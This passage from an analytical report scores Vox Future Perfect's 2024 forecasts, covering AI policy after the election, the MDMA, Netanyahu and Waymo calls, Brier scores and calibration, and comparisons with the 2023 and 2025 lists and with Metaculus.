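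Dropping the words "frontier models" and "catastrophic" would have made Colorado's act count, so "signed" would have resolved as yes and only "in force" as no. Even "in force" is not precise enough on its own, because the EU's act was formally in force for five months of 2024 without requiring any company to do anything. The best test of whether the law constrained AI developers that year is whether a legal duty had begun to apply to them.

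Each version also measures something different. A bill's passage shows what legislators were willing to support, while its signing also depends on the governor's judgement. A forecaster could have correctly predicted that a state legislature would pass a bill regulating the largest AI companies but wrongly expected Newsom to sign it. A single vague question would not have shown which prediction was right.

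### What the election changed

The list had no forecast about AI law, but its forecast about Trump had implications for Biden's executive order on AI. The order required companies training the most powerful models to tell the government about the training and share safety test results. It rested on presidential authority, so a new president could cancel it without Congress. Trump had promised to do so in December 2023, before the list came out, and the Republican platform of July 2024 included the same promise. He revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

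A reader could therefore have turned Matthews's 55 percent into a forecast about AI policy. If there was a 90 percent chance that Trump would keep the promise once elected, and almost no chance that a Democratic president would repeal the order, then the order had about a 50 percent chance of being gone soon after the inauguration. The election took place before the list's deadline and made the repeal possible after it.

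The House result also mattered. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state regulation of AI for ten years. The vote was 215 to 214, with no Democrats in favor. The Senate then removed the AI provision by 99 votes to 1, so states could continue to regulate AI.

As of December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Comparable laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

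## How the 24 forecasts resolved and scored

By a provisional count, 14 of the 24 forecasts for 2024 came true, nine did not and one is doubtful. The Brier score is about 0.24 to 0.25, roughly the score from giving every event a 50 percent chance. Vox published its own scorecard in late December 2024, but searches did not find it, so this count is the report's own and Vox's totals may differ.

The table covers ten of the forecasts. The other 14 are included in the totals, nine as true and five as false, but each outcome still needs to be checked.

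| Forecast | Probability | Came true? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US regulators approve MDMA therapy | 85% | No | 0.72 |
| Republicans take the Senate | 85% | Yes | 0.02 |
| Waymo expands to a new city | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Benjamin Netanyahu is removed as Israel's prime minister | 75% | No | 0.56 |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT-5 | 75% | No | 0.56 |
| Trump returns to the White House | 55% | Yes | 0.20 |
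| Democrats take the House | 55% | No | 0.30 |
| Oatly's share price stays at or below $5 | 55% or more | Yes | 0.20 or less |
| Bird flu leads to the culling of over 20 million poultry | 55% or more | Yes | 0.20 or less |
| More animal rights activists are sentenced to jail or prison | 40% | Doubtful | 0.16 or 0.36 |

### MDMA therapy

Future Perfect's most confident wrong forecast was that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would approve therapy assisted by MDMA (ecstasy), which it gave an 85 percent chance. Lykos Therapeutics had applied in December 2023 to sell the drug as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. The FDA turned the application down on 9 August 2024 and asked for another large trial.

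Optimism was reasonable in January. The treatment had done well in two late-stage trials. In the second, 71 percent of patients who received MDMA with therapy no longer met the criteria for the disorder, compared with 48 percent of those who received a placebo with the same therapy. The FDA had also given the treatment "breakthrough" status, which is meant to speed up promising drugs, and the agency approves roughly nine in ten new drugs submitted for approval.

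But this application was unusual. Most patients could tell whether they had taken MDMA, so their expectations may have accounted for some of the improvement. The treatment also combined a drug with psychotherapy, which the FDA does not regulate. In June the agency's outside advisers voted 9 to 2 that the data did not show the treatment worked, and 10 to 1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks.

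Most of these problems were visible before the forecast, so 85 percent was too close to the success rate for ordinary drugs. Timing was also a risk, because the FDA had not yet agreed to a fast review, and a standard one would have put the decision in mid-December, about two weeks before the end of the year.

The staff were more careful for 2025. They gave a 20 percent chance that anyone would submit a new application for a psychedelic therapy that year, and nobody did. Izzie Ramirez explained in Walsh's 2025 scorecard that such an application needs late-stage trials, which take years.

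### Netanyahu

Future Perfect gave a 75 percent chance that Netanyahu would lose office in 2024. He was deeply unpopular after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and polls suggested that his coalition would lose an election. But no election was due until October 2026, and he was still prime minister at the end of the year.

An unpopular Israeli prime minister can stay in office as long as the coalition holds. Netanyahu's coalition had 64 of the 120 seats in parliament, not counting the opposition party that joined for the war. Replacing him directly would have taken 61 votes for an alternative government, so at least five coalition members would have had to switch sides. Calling an early election also took 61 votes, and coalition members had little reason to want an election they were likely to lose.

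Even a successful vote for an early election might not have removed Netanyahu before the deadline. After parliament dissolved itself on 30 June 2022, the next elected government did not take office until 29 December. On that timetable, the coalition would have had to collapse by about mid-2024. Instead it grew to 68 seats in September, when Gideon Sa'ar's small party joined.

For 2025 the section made the opposite forecast, giving a 75 percent chance that Netanyahu would still be in office at the end of November, and he was. Walsh concluded that he had "learned not to bet against this man."

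### Waymo

Future Perfect gave an 80 percent chance that Waymo would expand to a new city, and the forecast came true. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, already served the public in Phoenix and San Francisco. In March 2024 it began offering free rides to selected members of the public in Los Angeles. It started charging in April and opened the service to everyone in November.

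"Expand" could mean testing cars, carrying invited passengers or running a commercial service. Los Angeles had all three by the end of the year, so the result is the same under any of these definitions.

Waymo had been open about its plans for Los Angeles, which made this forecast easier than the one about Netanyahu. The main risk was political, because California had suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and local officials objected to Waymo's expansion too. In *Looking Back at 2024*, Battelle (2024) gave himself a fail for predicting that cities would hold driverless cars back, but noted that limited service in a handful of cities did not make 2024 the year of the driverless car.

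### Two awkward resolutions

The hardest forecast to resolve gave a 40 percent chance that more animal rights activists would be sentenced to jail or prison. The reasoning, which the prediction market *Vox Future Perfect 2024* reproduces, began with Wayne Hsiung, whom a California court had jailed in late 2023 for his part in mass actions at factory farms. Hsiung and two other activists were due to stand trial in Madison, Wisconsin, in 2024.

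That trial never took place, because prosecutors dropped the charges in March. This removed the most obvious way for the forecast to come true, but a single activist being sentenced to jail would still be enough, so resolving it as a no requires knowing that there were no such sentences. The wording also leaves open which countries count and whether an activist has to be jailed for a protest.

Because of a typing error, the Oatly forecast is that the oat milk company's share price will not exceed $5 in 2023, a year that had already ended when the list came out. Manifold's *Vox Future Perfect 2024* corrects the year to 2024. The shares traded at around $1 in both years, so the forecast is true on either reading. It could look false now because Oatly combined every 20 of its US-traded shares into one in February 2025, and price charts adjusted for that change show 2024 prices well above $5.

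Two Manifold markets, one on Oatly and one on the poultry cull, were set to follow Vox's judgement. Both resolved as yes, which is indirect evidence that Vox marked the two forecasts as correct.

### The Brier score and calibration

Sorting the forecasts by probability shows where the points went. The activist forecast, the only one below 50 percent, is left out.

| Probability given | Forecasts | Expected to come true | Came true |
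|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 7 | about 6 | 6 |
| 70–75% | 6 | 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 55–65% | 10 | about 6 | 6 |

Forecasts in the top and bottom groups came true almost exactly as often as their probabilities implied. The whole shortfall is in the middle group, where only two of six forecasts came true. The misses include the forecasts about ChatGPT-5 and Netanyahu.

If six independent events each have a 75 percent chance of happening, two or fewer will happen about 4 percent of the time. At 70 percent each, the figure is 7 percent. The evidence of overconfidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because any of the three groups could have been the outlier.

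The Brier score is just as hard to interpret. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave these probabilities should expect a score of about 0.20, and luck alone would typically move it by about 0.04 in either direction. A score of 0.24 or 0.25 is therefore disappointing but not surprising. The score is also sensitive to individual resolutions, since changing one 75 percent forecast from a miss to a hit would lower it by about 0.02.

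The hit count is even less informative, because someone guessing by coin toss would get at least 14 of 23 right about one time in five. Twenty-four forecasts are too few to tell whether the group was moderately skilled and had an unlucky year or had very little skill.

### Comparison with 2023 and 2025

Future Perfect did somewhat better in 2023 than in 2024, and much better in 2025, at least by threshold scoring. The last column applies the 2025 rule to all three years, counting a forecast that was neither right nor wrong as half a win.

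| Year | Correct | Incorrect | Neither | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14 | 7 | 2 | .652 |
| 2024 (provisional) | 14 | 9 | 1 | .604 |
| 2025 | 19 | 4 | 2 | .800 |

Vox reported that 14 of its 23 predictions for 2023 came true and seven did not, leaving two uncounted. Excluding those two would give a score of .667 (14 of 21). The difference in rules matters little.

A bigger difference is that the 2025 list had 13 forecasts below 50 percent, compared with only one in 2024. The 13 included a 5 percent chance that Trump would dissolve the Department of Education and a 10 percent chance that Jerome Powell would no longer chair the Federal Reserve. Forecasts like these count as correct when the event does not happen. The headline of Walsh's scorecard refers to 19 predictions that "came true", but ten of those were forecasts of events that did not happen.

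The 23 resolved forecasts for 2025 have a Brier score of 0.155, far better than the provisional figure for 2024. Most of the advantage comes from the 11 resolved forecasts below 50 percent, which average 0.10, while the 12 above 50 percent average 0.20. Nine of those 12 (75 percent) came true, compared with an average stated probability of 68 percent, so they show no sign of overconfidence. The score for all 25 forecasts would be between 0.15 and 0.19, depending on how the two undecided ones resolve.

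The 2025 results also contain a neat example of what threshold scoring gets wrong. Four of the resolved forecasts were at 30 percent, and one of those events happened, about as often as it should have. It was a gambling scandal that took a baseball All-Star out of the game, and Vox had to mark it as an incorrect call. The forecaster, Dylan Scott, accepted that verdict under the rules but thought he had been "onto something". (The player was technically on paid leave, which Scott chose to treat as a suspension.)

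Some correct forecasts were based on poor estimates. Kenny Torrella gave a 55 percent chance that sales of antibiotics for livestock had risen by at least 0.5 percent in 2024. They rose by 15.8 percent, and he admitted he had badly underestimated the increase. Marina Bolotnikova was right that electric cars would pass 10 percent of new US car sales, but thought she might be "wrong in spirit" because buyers were rushing to use a tax credit before it expired.

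The largest single error in 2025 was Walsh's 75 percent forecast of a ceasefire in Ukraine. He later thought he had put too much weight on how tired both sides were of the war and too little on how much they cared about not losing. The error resembles two misses from 2024, on Netanyahu and ChatGPT-5. In all three cases, there was strong pressure for change but nothing forced it by the deadline. Each forecast was at 75 percent, and their combined scoring penalty equals that of nearly seven forecasts at 50 percent.

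The staff also set the thresholds for their own numerical forecasts, which partly determined whether those forecasts succeeded. They had predicted that bird flu would kill more than 50 million birds in 2023, but only about 19 million had been culled by 21 December of that year, according to Manifold's copy of the 2024 forecast. They lowered the threshold to 20 million for 2024, and that forecast was correct. They raised it to 30 million for 2025, and nearly 54 million birds had been culled by mid-December.

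### What the Metaculus forecasts add

The 2025 partnership with Metaculus made it possible to account for how hard the questions were by comparing Vox's scores with the crowd's. A Brier score of 0.20 is impressive if the crowd scored 0.25 but poor if the crowd scored 0.12. Vox also promised to publish the crowd's combined forecasts alongside its own, so readers could see before the year began where the journalists disagreed with the crowd.

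Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* was better timed than earlier comparisons. It asked people to take part before Vox published its numbers on 1 January, so the crowd could not simply copy them. The Manifold markets on the 2024 list had no such protection because they opened with Vox's reasoning already on the page. They were also tiny. The three on Oatly, poultry and activists attracted two to six traders each, too few for their prices to mean much.

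Vox's forecasts can be compared with Metaculus's only where both answered the same question, and some of the wording differed. Vox gave a 25 percent chance that the World Health Organization would declare the H5N1 bird flu a pandemic. Metaculus asked whether the WHO would declare H5 bird flu a "Public Health Emergency of International Concern", a formal alarm it can raise well before a disease becomes a pandemic. A crowd forecast above 25 percent on that question would not have meant the crowd disagreed with Vox.

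Vox's question about Elon Musk and Trump also differed from the Metaculus version. Matthews counted the friendship as over if either man clearly disparaged the other in public at least three times. Metaculus asked whether Musk would both stop being Trump's adviser and face public criticism from Trump. If Musk had insulted Trump three times and Trump had never criticized him, the friendship would have been over by Matthews's definition, but the Metaculus question would still have resolved as no.

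Pooling many people's forecasts doesn't fix a vague criterion either. One of the tournament's questions was whether formal recognition of animal sentience would increase. The 116 people who answered it gave a combined forecast of 47 percent, and Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous.
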